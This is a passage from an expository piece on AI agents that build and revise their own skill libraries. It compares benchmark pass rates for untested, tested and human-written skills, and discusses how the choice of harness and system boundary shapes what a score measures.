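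*SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills after seeing the task and used them immediately, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can build a useful library before it knows which tasks it will face.

### Skills that agents test and revise

Agents write much better skills if they can try them out. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, describe an agent that starts with a nearly empty skill and repeats these steps:

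1. It examines records of attempts at the task with the current skill and works out what went wrong.
2. It writes one or two revised skills and explains the changes.
3. It tests them and sends each one to a separate reviewer, which rejects changes that have no substance and skills that the agent never loads.
4. It decides which version to continue from, or stops.

The instructions for this procedure are themselves a skill, so the agent can use the procedure to improve the procedure. Tao and colleagues had it do this on practice problems from several domains, then used the improved procedure to write skills for 83 SkillsBench tasks. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote the skills and used them, so a stronger teacher cannot explain the results:

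| Source of the skill | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No skill | 45.5 |
| Agent, without testing | 42.9 |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier system that revises skills by a fixed procedure | 54.5 |
| People | 56.4 |
| Skill∞, original procedure | 55.9 |
| Skill∞, improved procedure | 60.7 |

The agent again did slightly worse with its own untested skills than with no skills, but it did better with its tested skills than with skills written by people. Most of the improvement seems to come from testing and revision, because even the original procedure scored 13 points higher than the untested skills. Letting the agent improve the procedure added about five more points.

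The comparison was unequal because the agent could revise its skills using scored practice, while people had written theirs independently of the benchmark. People might also have done better with such feedback. The human-written skills still scored higher in cybersecurity (68.6% to 51.4%), natural science (67.1% to 57.1%) and finance (37.8% to 26.7%). The agent's largest lead was in mathematics, at 92% to 40%, but that category had only five tasks.

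Skill∞ needs people to provide practice tasks and automatic checks, but not to write its skills. The more closely the practice resembles the test, the less we can learn from the scores about tasks nobody foresaw. If a new task came with no way to check the answer, the agent would have little more than an untested draft. During practice, the agents read an average of 8.7 million tokens to produce each skill, which makes sense mainly for skills they will use many times.

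### What depends on the boundary

Which system gets credit for a result depends on what we count as part of the agent. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 passed 43% of the SkillsBench tasks by itself and 61% with human-written skills. The higher figure is for a system that includes the work of the people who wrote the skills. The harness also matters. With the same skills, the same model passed only 53% in a different harness, OpenHands. Each figure measures a different system, so none of them is the model's true score.

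Whether a system counts as general also depends on where one draws its boundary. Deep Blue together with its engineers was general in a way that Deep Blue alone was not, and a collection of services could be general even if none of the individual services were.

Counting the program-maker as part of the agent does not change what a new task requires. If neither the stored programs nor a simple combination of them can handle it, something has to make a new program, which takes time and information about the task. A robot on Mars may have to wait more than 40 minutes for a reply from Earth. Counting its engineers as part of the system might make that system general, but the robot would still have to rely on the programs it has or can make on the spot for any problem that can't wait that long.
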